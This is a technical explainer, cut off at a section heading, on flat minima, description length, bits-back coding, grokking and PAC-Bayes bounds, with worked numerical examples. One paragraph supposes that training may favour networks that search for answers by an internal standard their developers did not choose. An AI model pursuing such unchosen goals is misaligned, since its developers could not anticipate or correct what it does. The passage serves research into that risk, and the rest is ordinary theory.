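# Flat minima, stochastic gradient noise and minimum description length

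## The claim that flat solutions are simple solutions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. A large network can usually fit its examples in many ways, but only some of these fits carry over to new inputs. Since they all do equally well on the training examples, researchers have looked for another property of a trained network that would separate them.

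At a *flat minimum*, a network's error on its training examples is low and stays low when the weights change by a noticeable amount. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed deliberately searching for flat minima in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and developed the idea at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, and that a network with a short description should do well on new data. Later researchers claimed that ordinary training tends toward flat minima even without such a search. A stronger version of this claim is that the resulting networks have learned general procedures and not just stored answers.

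### Training on a loss curve

The *training loss* is the average penalty for wrong outputs over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output on the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is the correct output, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference between them. The *test error* is the network's error rate on examples it was not trained on. A network *generalizes* when its test error is low too.

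If a network has only one weight, its loss plotted against that weight is a curve with valleys. *Gradient descent* starts somewhere on the curve, then repeatedly measures the slope and moves the weight downhill: $w \leftarrow w - \eta L'(w)$, where $\eta$ is the *step size*, or learning rate. With many weights, there is one slope per weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow, so most people estimate it at each step from a small random *batch* of examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and the random difference between the batch's gradient and the full one is *SGD noise*. It makes the weight jitter on its way down. Many training recipes also include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step.

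The valleys differ in width. In the one-dimensional picture of *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), a minimum is flat if a wide region around it has roughly the same error, and sharp otherwise. Close to the bottom, at $w^*$, most valleys look like a parabola:

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,(w-w^*)^2$$

The number $h$ is the curvature (second derivative) of the loss. If $h = 1$, shifting the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005. If $h = 100$, the same shift raises it by 0.5, and the weight can move by only 0.01 before the loss rises by more than 0.005. So the weight in the sharp valley must be specified to roughly one more decimal place.

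With many weights, $h$ becomes a matrix, the *Hessian*, which holds the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The *top eigenvalue* is the largest of these curvatures, and the *trace* is their sum. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews measurements showing that trained networks tend to have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, so a typical valley is steep in a few directions and almost level in the rest.

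*Sharpness* is a loose term for how curved the loss is at a point. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can disagree. Some use an eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, and others use the highest loss within a fixed distance of the point. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the size of the connected region where the error stays roughly constant.

### Sending a network as a message

The word "simple" needs a definition as well, and here it comes from coding. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined two people. The sender has the training inputs and the correct outputs. The receiver has only the inputs and needs the outputs. Both know the shape of the network but not its weights. The sender trains the network and sends the weights, then sends a correction for each example where the network's output is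 off. The receiver runs the network, applies the corrections, and ends up with exactly the correct outputs. The *description length* is the size of the whole message:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the weights} + \text{bits for the errors}$$

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys the resulting theory. The description includes both the network and the corrections to its predictions, so the principle penalizes a crude network for needing many corrections and an elaborate one for taking many bits to describe.

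If both parties have agreed on a probability for each possible outcome, they can send an outcome of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. When the network gives the correct answer a probability of one half, the correction therefore takes one bit. At 99 percent, it takes about 0.015 bits. The usual training loss for classification is the average of this quantity, up to the choice of logarithm, so lowering the training loss shortens the second part of the message.

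The sender and receiver have to agree on a code for the weights before anyone sees the data. This code amounts to a probability distribution over weights, called the *prior*. If the prior is a bell curve around zero and the sender writes every weight to the same fine precision, the number of bits needed to send a weight grows with its square, and minimizing the total message length is equivalent to training with weight decay. Hinton and van Camp regarded this as a crude version of the minimum description length principle, because it sends every weight with the same number of digits even when fewer would do.

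Their remedy was to send a vague weight. After training, the sender holds a whole distribution over weights, the *posterior*, which is wide wherever precision doesn't matter. The cost of conveying it is the *KL divergence* of the posterior $Q$ from the prior $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\log_2 \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right]$$

This is the expected extra length from coding draws of $Q$ with a code built for $P$. Suppose a weight has eight possible values, all equally likely under the prior, so that naming one takes three bits. If two of the eight work equally well, the sender picks between them with one random bit and sends the choice in three bits. The receiver, who by the end has all the correct outputs, can rerun the sender's training, see that two values would have worked, and recover the random bit. That bit could have carried some other message, so the sender deducts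 it, and the net length is two bits. If all eight values had worked, the net length would have been zero.

### Storing sums and computing them

Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock with 97 hours, so 60 plus 50 makes 110, which wraps round to 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 of them for training and the other 7,527 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 61 as the neighbour of 60.

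A *lookup solution* is a network that fits the training examples with separate machinery for each one. It can get all 1,882 training sums right, but it can only guess at the rest, and a guess is right about one time in 97. Naming one answer out of 97 takes 6.6 bits, so a plain table of the training answers takes about 12,400 bits. Sending the answers without a network requires the same number of bits, and each further example adds to the total.

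A *reusable algorithm* is a computation in the network that serves many inputs, including unseen ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one found in a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned addition modulo 113. With 97 in place of 113, the network represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi k a/97$, for some whole number $k$. It combines the values for $a$ and $b$ using the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, which gives the cosine and sine of the angle for $a+b$. Full turns leave an angle's cosine and sine unchanged, so wrapping round at 97 needs no extra step. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/97)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct $c$.

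If the network used only one value of $k$, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With $k=1$, for example, the two answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of $k$, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them. Nanda and Chan's network relied on five values. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, performance fell to chance; when they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies, it improved slightly. So, at least in small cases, one can check whether a network contains a reusable algorithm.

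The same network can move from a memorized table to a rule during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, without weight decay, on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Grokking is their name for this jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training set. Training accuracy was near perfect before and after the jump, so it cannot distinguish a memorized table from a rule.

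Description length might, although a raw count of weights would suggest the opposite. The transformers of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 weights outside their input and output tables. At 32 bits each, that is 12.8 million bits, a thousand times as many as it takes to list the 1,882 answers in the addition example. For its description to be shorter than that list, a network of that size would have to average about a thirtieth of a bit per weight, so nearly all of its weights, or combinations of them, would have to take almost no bits to send. That is conceivable, given how many directions in weight space are almost flat, and *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed experimentally that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits for the parameters are included.

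### The four links

Put together, the argument has four links:

1. A flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one with the same loss.
2. A network with a shorter description generalizes better.
3. Training tends to end at flat minima.
4. The networks that training reaches in this way contain reusable algorithms.

Each of these can be true or false independently. Flat minima might generalize well even if training never gets near them, or training might reliably end in flat minima that generalize no better than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) similarly separates the assumption that flat minima generalize from the assumption that gradient descent finds large-volume minima.

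AI safety researchers care about this claim because a procedure that searches for answers can be much shorter to write down than a list of stored answers. If training favors compact solutions, it may therefore favor networks that search for answers instead of storing them. Such a network could search by an internal standard that its developers did not choose and find answers they never anticipated.

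Whether a flat solution takes fewer bits to describe depends on how one measures flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count the precision that each weight needs. But in many common networks, scaling some weights up and others down can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing the function, so curvature cannot measure the length of the function's shortest description.

The step from bits to generalization has better mathematical support from PAC-Bayes bounds, which are high-probability limits on test error. Grünwald and Roos note that it is still a less direct use of the principle than usual, because one observes that the trained weights compress the data and infers that they should generalize, rather than searching for the shortest description. The inference also runs only from short descriptions to good generalization. A long description may just reflect a poor choice of code, so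 a sharp minimum that generalizes well does not refute the argument. Flat minima that generalize badly are more of a problem, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* cites experiments in which flatness was associated with worse generalization. It also suggests that flat minima may do badly when data are scarce. This is compatible with the coding argument, because with few examples even a network with a short description can take more bits than the answers it replaces, and the argument then gives no reason to expect it to generalize.

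Huang and Deng report that SGD noise is stronger along more curved directions, which tends to move the weights out of sharp valleys. They also report that this bias away from sharp valleys can reverse when the noise in the training labels is uneven. Power and Burda's group found that extra noise during training helped on their small tasks. They thought this was consistent with a drift toward flatter minima, but left measuring flatness for later work.

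The link from compactness to reusable algorithms looks like the weakest of the four. A short description need not be a general rule. For five training sums the table takes 33 bits, and it is hard to see how any machinery for rotating angles could take fewer. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found a similar crossover in the size of the weights that a network needs to give confident answers. On their account, memorizing needs smaller weights than the general solution does until the training data passes a critical amount, after which the general solution needs smaller ones. When they further trained networks that had already grokked on a small enough dataset, test accuracy collapsed again. Weight size is not the same measure as flatness, however, and it may not be essential to grokking either. In the modular arithmetic experiments of *When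 Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay reached general solutions while their weights kept growing.

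## Why a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe

A weight is a real number, and no finite message can give all of its digits. The sender in Hinton and van Camp's story therefore has to round each weight, and the curvature of the loss determines how coarsely. At curvature $h$, a shift of $\delta$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, so if the two parties tolerate a rise of up to $\epsilon$, the largest shift they can accept is

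$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{h}}$$

Take the earlier tolerance of 0.005, which allowed a shift of 0.1 at curvature 1 and 0.01 at curvature 100, and a weight that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In the flatter valley, ten windows of width 0.2 cover the whole range, so the sender only has to name one of ten, which takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. In the sharper one, the windows are 0.02 wide, there are a hundred of them, and naming one takes 6.6 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender can code several weights together. Three weights with ten windows each have 1,000 combinations, which fit into ten bits.) In general, the cost of a weight on this range is

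$$\log_2\frac{1}{\delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{h}{2\epsilon}\ \text{bits}$$

so each fourfold rise in curvature costs one more bit. The same quantity appears in Bayesian statistics. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* compares the width of the posterior's peak for a single weight with the width of its prior, and calls the result the Occam factor. In the flatter valley here the ratio is one tenth, and $-\log_2(1/10)$ is again 3.3 bits.

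The tolerance of 0.005 minimizes the length of the whole message. Rounding more coarsely saves bits on the weight but lengthens the corrections. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a rise of $\epsilon$ in the average loss over $n$ examples adds $n\epsilon/\ln 2$ bits of corrections. The total length is smallest at $\epsilon = 1/(2n)$, which is 0.005 for 100 examples. Halving this tolerance would add half a bit to the weight and save only 0.36 bits of corrections, while doubling it would save half a bit on the weight and add 0.72 bits of corrections. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tolerance proportional to $1/n$ is also the right one in a much more general setting. With $\epsilon = 1/(2n)$, the weight takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(nh)$ bits, so it should be described with more digits as the number of examples grows.

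### Many weights

With many weights, the same calculation applies along each of the perpendicular directions of the Hessian, whose curvatures are $h_1, h_2, \dots$ Apart from a constant that depends on the allowed range, the total is

$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(n h_i)\ \text{bits}$$

If one minimum is four times flatter than another in a million directions, its description is a million bits shorter, but if it is flatter only in the steepest direction, the saving is one bit. We can therefore learn very little about the description length from the top eigenvalue alone.

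The trace is also an imperfect guide. Suppose one network has two directions with curvatures 1 and 100, and another has two with curvature 50.5 each. Both have a trace of 101. With 100 training examples, the first pair takes 10.0 bits to describe and the second takes 12.3, because the flatter direction in the first pair saves more bits than the steeper one adds. The formula fails for a direction with no curvature, to which it assigns minus infinity bits, so Urdshals and colleagues measure the volume of low-loss weights instead.

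Engineers shrink trained networks by storing each weight with fewer bits, and they use curvature to decide which parts of the network can tolerate this. *HAWQ* (2019) bases the decision on the top eigenvalue of each block of layers. In its tests, moving one block's weights at a time along the most curved direction changed the loss more for blocks with larger eigenvalues. The eigenvalues differed between blocks by orders of magnitude. By the formula above, a thousandfold increase in curvature requires about five more bits per weight.

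A follow-up, *HAWQ-V2* (2019), gives more bits to blocks with a larger average trace. This suits such systems because they round all the weights in a block to the same grid. The rounding errors are therefore about equally large in every direction, and the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. The sum of their logarithms is the right measure only when the sender can choose a separate precision for each direction.

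### The box of acceptable weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the saving part of training in 1994. They first fix a tolerable training error. Any setting of the weights that stays below it is acceptable, and around each acceptable setting they draw a box whose edges run parallel to the weight axes. The half-width $\Delta w_i$ says how far weight $i$ can move while all the others move within their own limits. In the 1994 version, the box extends as far as the training error remains tolerable. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber let it extend as far as the network's outputs on the training inputs stay nearly the same. The cost of the weights is then

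$$B = -\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i$$

A weight with a half-width of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to describe, and one with a half-width of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits, as calculated above. Widening the allowed range beyond −1 to 1 adds the same number of bits to every weight.

The 1997 paper gives a code for this. The sender starts with the interval of all allowed values and repeatedly halves it, writing one bit each time to say which half contains the weight. The sender stops once the remaining interval fits inside the box. For a weight of 0.3 with a half-width of 0.1, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4. Successive cuts leave the intervals 0 to 1, 0 to 0.5, 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.375. The last fits inside the box, so the weight takes four bits. With a half-width of 0.01, it takes eight. The code uses slightly more bits than necessary because it can only shrink the interval by half.

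After this, the receiver knows a small box that contains the weights, but not where in the box they are. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's scheme, the sender also says how far the outputs at the middle of the box differ from the intended ones. The receiver then moves toward flatter weights until the difference matches the one the sender gave. The receiver can do this without the correct outputs, because the 1997 measure of flatness depends only on the inputs, which the receiver already has.

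A box with edges along the axes can miss much of a valley. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, with curvature 1. One weight can then rise by any amount if the other falls by the same amount, so the valley runs diagonally. The box has to allow for both weights moving in the same direction, so each weight gets a half-width of 0.05 and takes 4.3 bits to describe, or 8.6 for the pair. Sending only the sum would take 4.3 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that their boxes may underestimate the volume of a flat minimum, but they report that the search works well anyway.

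### Why the box has to be equally flat

Two conditions fix the shape of the box. Let $g_i$ be the sensitivity of the output to weight $i$, meaning how fast the output changes as that weight moves. For a network with $d$ weights and one output, the first condition limits the largest output change anywhere in the box:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i|\,\Delta w_i\Big)^2 \le \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the tolerated squared change. Many boxes satisfy the first condition, including some that are long in one direction and very thin in another. The second condition requires every weight to contribute equally, so that $g_i^2\,\Delta w_i^2$ is the same for all $i$.

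The second condition is needed because the volume of a box does not determine how much the outputs vary inside it. If two weights have sensitivities 1 and 10, a box with half-widths 0.1 and 0.01 lets each weight change the output by at most 0.1. Swapping the half-widths keeps the volume the same, so the weights take the same number of bits to describe. But the second weight can now change the output by up to 1, and the average squared change over the box is fifty times as large, so the sender would need extra bits to correct the outputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber prove that, among boxes of equal volume, the one that satisfies the second condition has the smallest average output change and therefore the shortest expected description. They add that the first condition alone amounts to ordinary sensitivity reduction, which other researchers had already tried.

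Solving the two conditions together gives $\Delta w_i = \sqrt{\tau}/(d\,|g_i|)$. For a network with one output the cost then simplifies to

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log_2 |g_i| + \text{constant}$$

When the network has several outputs, a further term pushes them toward equal sensitivity, which encourages them to share hidden units. *Flat minimum search* averages $B$ over the training inputs, adds a multiple of it to the training error, and runs gradient descent on the total. Since $B$ contains first derivatives, its gradient requires second derivatives. A shortcut for multiplying by the Hessian keeps the computation per step proportional to the number of weights, as in ordinary training.

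Because of the logarithm, making an unimportant weight even less important further lowers the penalty. A weight that can take any value in its range without affecting the output needs no bits to send and is effectively absent from the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call such a weight pruned. To keep the logarithm from going to minus infinity, they replaced any derivative below $10^{-20}$ with that value.

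Unlike weight decay, flat minimum search can favor large weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained 20 small recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in at the next time step) with two hidden units each on a task that needs only one. All 20 solved the task. Connections with weights around −30 held one of the hidden units off so strongly that it didn't react to small changes in its weights. Conversely, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, a small weight can carry a lot of information in its later digits, and in principle a single weight could store an entire text. Counting the digits that matter would capture this information, which a penalty on weight size would miss.

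### How well the search worked

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's first test was a noisy classification task. Each example is a point in the plane, and the network has to decide whether the point's horizontal coordinate is above zero. They drew the points from a bell curve, gave 5 percent of them the wrong label, and then added a little noise to the coordinates. Using two million points, they estimated that no method can get below an error of 9.27 percent. They trained ten networks with flat minimum search and ten with plain backpropagation (gradient training without a penalty), using the same 200 points and matching initial weights. Each network had 20 hidden units.

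On 120,000 test points, the backpropagation networks had error rates between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above the best possible. The flat minimum networks were between 0 and 0.25 points above it, averaging under 0.1. Training had pruned everything from them except one hidden unit and the horizontal input, leaving the smallest network that solves the task.

This is clearly better than using no penalty. However, the task suits a pruning method unusually well, because the right answer needs only one unit, and the experiment does not compare flatness with any other penalty. All the networks used the same 200 points, so the narrow spread of the results reflects different initial weights and does not measure how much the results would vary across other samples of data.

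In the stock-market tests, networks predicted changes in the DAX, the German share index. These tests do include other methods, among them weight decay and optimal brain surgeon, which uses the Hessian to find and delete weights that a trained network can do without. The score is the sum of the changes whose direction a network predicted correctly, minus the sum of those it got wrong, as a percentage of the total movement, so 100 is perfect and 0 is break-even. The quarterly averages cover seven runs per method, and the other averages cover ten.

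| | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training / test examples | 24 / 68 | 228 / 100 | 320 / 100 |
| Backpropagation | 37.8 | 41.6 | 8.1 |
| Optimal brain surgeon | 41.7 | 40.4 | 10.7 |
| Weight decay | 43.5 | 40.8 | 13.0 |
| Flat minimum search | 43.6 | 44.4 | 21.3 |

Flat minimum search has the highest average in every column, but only the weekly gap is large. Its worst weekly run scored 18.1, above every competitor's average. It leads weight decay by about a tenth of a point in the quarterly test, which has 68 test examples. The 1994 paper's claim that the method does up to 63 percent better than the best competitor can only refer to something like the weekly result.

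Flat minimum search's lead also depends on the score. Weight decay had a slightly lower mean squared error on the test examples in all three tests: 1.10 against 1.16, 0.45 against 0.47, and 0.33 against 0.35. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber discount these figures because an investor cares about the direction of a change, and because their networks tend to give strong outputs, so the few wrong ones produce large squared errors. That is reasonable for a trader, but under the usual code for numerical outputs, the corrections get longer as the squared error grows. Their method, which they justified by description length, therefore did slightly worse than weight decay on the measure closest to description length.

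### Getting the bits back

Rounding requires the sender to choose a grid. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that for neural networks this choice affects the trade-off between the two parts of the message. Hinton and van Camp had already avoided this problem in 1993 by using vague weights and an argument they called "bits back". In *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, Honkela and Valpola (2004) trace the coding scheme to a 1990 paper by Chris Wallace.

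In their full version, the posterior $Q$ for a weight is a bell curve, and the two parties agree in advance on an extremely fine grid with spacing $t$ as well as on the prior $P$. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one grid value $w$ from $Q$.
2. The sender transmits $w$ with the code built for $P$. This takes $-\log_2 t - \log_2 P(w)$ bits, which is a lot when $t$ is tiny.
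3. The sender transmits the corrections for a network with these weights, and the receiver works out all the correct outputs.
4. The receiver now has the full training set, runs the same training algorithm as the sender, and obtains the same $Q$.
5. Knowing both $Q$ and $w$, the receiver works out which random bits led to that choice. There were $-\log_2 t - \log_2 Q(w)$ of them.

As in the earlier example with eight values, the sender subtracts these bits from the description length. The two terms in $t$ then cancel, and the average of what remains over the possible picks is the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$.

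The window from the first calculation illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the prior is uniform from −1 to 1 and the posterior is uniform over a window of width 0.2. On a grid of 1,024 points, naming a value takes 10 bits. About 102 of the points fall inside the window, so the receiver recovers 6.7 bits and the net description length is 3.3 bits. On a grid of about a million points, naming a value takes 20 bits and the receiver recovers 16.7, so the net description length is still 3.3 bits.

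For bell curves with means $\mu_P, \mu_Q$ and standard deviations $\sigma_P, \sigma_Q$, the cost of a weight is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \log_2\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 - \sigma_P^2 + (\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_P^2\ln 2}$$

More noise in the weight, meaning a larger $\sigma_Q$, reduces the bits needed to describe the weight, but it also makes the network's outputs less accurate and the corrections longer. With 100 examples and a prior of standard deviation 1, the best compromise is a $\sigma_Q$ of about 0.1 at curvature 1 and about 0.01 at curvature 100, the same widths that rounding gave. If the mean of the weight is at the center of the prior, the weight takes 2.6 bits in the first case and 5.9 in the second, again a difference of 3.3 bits. Where the loss has no curvature, the posterior can equal the prior and the weight takes zero bits, so the formula still works in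 completely flat directions.

Honkela and Valpola show that the best $Q$ is the exact Bayesian posterior, and that any other choice lengthens the message by its KL divergence from the posterior. Hinton and van Camp used independent noise on each weight, which has the same drawback as a box aligned with the axes. David MacKay told them that in normally trained networks, the tolerable errors in different weights are strongly correlated. They hoped their method would push the network toward weights whose noise was independent, since their calculation overestimates the message length when the noise is correlated.

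Later work on flatness still relies on this argument. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) uses it to quantify the bits a flat minimum saves, and Yang and colleagues interpret the KL term in PAC-Bayes bounds as the length of such a message.

Hinton and van Camp tried their method on a hard problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. They had 105 training examples and a network with 521 weights. Of five runs, the one with the lowest total cost had a test error of 0.286, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. The same network trained without any penalty had an error of 0.967, and weight decay gave 0.317.

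However, the network with the shortest description was useless because it predicted the average for every molecule. All its weights were equal except for one constant in the output. Training reached the better solution only because Hinton and van Camp counted the weights' description length at a twentieth of its full value at first and raised this to the full value in stages. They called the useless network's shorter description "a serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of describing the weights. The description method seems more likely to be at fault, since a prior better suited to the weights of a useful network would have shortened that network's description.

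### Whether flat minimum search avoids a prior

A single bell curve that the sender and receiver fix in advance as the prior may suit the final weights badly, so that they take many bits to describe. Hinton and van Camp therefore let the training data adjust the prior too, using a mixture of five bell curves whose centers, widths and proportions changed during training. They described this as "a funny kind of prior". The receiver can't know a prior that depends on the correct outputs, so the sender would strictly have to transmit it as well. Hinton and van Camp didn't count the bits this would take. The number is probably small, since the mixture has only 14 free numbers for 521 weights, but a standard PAC-Bayes bound would not allow them to be left out.

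Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought there might be no good prior over weights that suits every network and training set. Their method, flat minimum search, doesn't require one and instead uses a prior over the functions that a network can compute.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own derivation weakens this claim. They define the prior probability of a function as the chance of getting it by drawing weights at random from a distribution $p(w)$, which is a prior over weights. A box with more volume is more probable only if $p(w)$ is roughly uniform. The interval-halving code relies on the same assumption, because it splits the allowed range into equal halves and uses one bit for each split. In most of the experiments, that range was −30 to 30. They even mention that applying the bits-back argument to a uniform prior over the weights gives their description length.

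Using a uniform prior still means choosing how to write the weights and how wide a range to allow. Suppose the two parties write a weight as the cube of another number and spread the prior evenly over that number. A window from −0.1 to 0.1 then takes 1.1 bits instead of 3.3, and one from 0.2 to 0.4 takes 3.7. The network computes the same outputs as before, but the code now uses fewer bits for weights near zero. If the range is widened to run from −30 to 30 under the original uniform prior, a weight with a half-width of 0.1 takes 8.2 bits, while a pruned weight takes none on any range. Pruning therefore shortens the full message more when the range is wider.

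Hochreiter and Schmidhuber choose a prior, and toward the end of their 1997 appendix they list an appropriate choice of prior belief among the assumptions their method needs. They don't fit the prior to the data, and it doesn't favor small weights, which is why their networks could use weights of 30 to switch units off. Their measure of flatness also uses only the training inputs. The receiver has these from the start, so the sender doesn't need to send the kind of extra bits that Hinton and van Camp left out.

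## Turning description length into a bound on test error

Suppose someone picks a network before seeing any data and then tests it on $n$ examples drawn independently from one source. The error rate on these examples will usually be close to the network's true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured rate is too low by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With 1,000 examples, the chance of an underestimate of more than five percentage points is below 1 percent.

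This doesn't work for a trained network, because training selects the network for doing well on these very examples. Among many candidates, some will have a low training error by luck. The remedy is to fix an overall chance of failure $\delta$ and divide it among the candidates in advance, giving each candidate $w$ the share $\delta P(w)$, where $P$ is the prior. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to this share and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

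$$R(w) \le \hat R(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(w)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R(w)$ is the error rate on the training examples and $R(w)$ is the true error rate, which the test error estimates. The first term under the root is the number of bits needed to send $w$, times $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). A short description therefore limits the test error, provided the code was fixed before anyone saw the data.

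The bound depends mainly on the number of bits per training example. The square root is about 0.06 at 0.01 bits per example, 0.19 at 0.1 bits and 0.59 at one bit. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no lower than the error rate of guessing. The plain table of sums modulo 97 takes 6.6 bits per example, which gives a square root of 1.5. Its bound is therefore vacuous, and its perfect score on the training sums does not guarantee any accuracy on other sums.

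### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A flat minimum contains many acceptable settings of the weights, and the PAC-Bayes theorem uses this by bounding the average error over a whole posterior. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a version that David McAllester introduced and Andreas Maurer tightened. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ training examples, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

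$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[R(w)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[\hat R(w)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\cdot\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The left side is the expected loss on new data when we draw fresh weights from $Q$ before each prediction. The first term on the right is the average loss on the training examples, with weights drawn the same way. The KL divergence, here in bits, is the net message length needed to send a draw from $Q$ with bits-back coding. The last term under the root grows as the allowed chance of failure shrinks. For 50,000 examples and a 5 percent chance of failure, it is 9.1, which has the same effect on the bound as adding 13 bits to the KL divergence.

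The inequality holds for every $Q$ at once, so we can choose the posterior after training, including how much noise it contains. We can't do this with the prior, but we can list candidate priors beforehand, pick one after training, and add the bits needed to name it to the description length. Naming one of 1,024 priors takes ten bits.

The theorem also requires the loss to have an upper limit. The usual training loss grows without limit as the network's probability for the correct answer approaches zero, so researchers either bound the error rate instead or keep the network's probabilities above some small value.

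### Where flatness enters

Put a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction around the trained weights $w^*$. Let the prior be a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_P$ around $w_0$, the random weights from which training started. If the noise is small enough for the parabola to describe the valley, the average training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L(w)\big] \approx L(w^*) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i$$

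The second term is the rise in loss under noise. As with rounding every weight to the same grid, it depends on the trace of the Hessian. Summed over the weights, the earlier formula for the KL divergence between bell curves splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \underbrace{d\left(\log_2\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2-\sigma_P^2}{2\sigma_P^2\ln 2}\right)}_{\text{precision}} + \underbrace{\frac{\|w^*-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma_P^2\ln 2}}_{\text{distance}}$$

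The precision part of the description length is smaller at a flat minimum because the weights can take more noise for the same rise in loss. The distance part depends on how far training moved the weights, not on flatness.

The example network has 1,000 weights and 50,000 training examples. The prior has a standard deviation of 1, and the bound has a 5 percent chance of failing. Training has moved every weight by 0.5 and reached a loss of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two columns compare minima whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100, each with a noise level close to the best for that minimum.

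| | Flat minimum | Sharp minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average curvature | 0.01 | 1 |
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Training loss | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Rise in loss under noise | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Precision | 3,602 bits | 6,923 bits |
| Distance | 180 bits | 180 bits |
| Square-root term | 0.162 | 0.222 |
| Bound on expected test loss | 0.195 | 0.255 |

The sharp minimum takes about 3,300 more bits, which adds 0.06 to its bound. If it had the flat minimum's noise of 0.05, the formula would put the sharp minimum's rise in loss at 1.25, above the top of the scale. But the distance the weights move in training can outweigh flatness. If training had moved each weight of the flat network by 5 instead of 0.5, its bound would be 0.42, much worse than the sharp network's.

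The example also shows why it is hard to usefully bound the test error of networks of realistic size. With a million weights at the flat network's 3.8 bits each, the square-root term alone would be about 5. A useful bound requires a posterior that is almost as wide as the prior in most directions, or a shorter way to describe the network.

### Bounds for image classifiers

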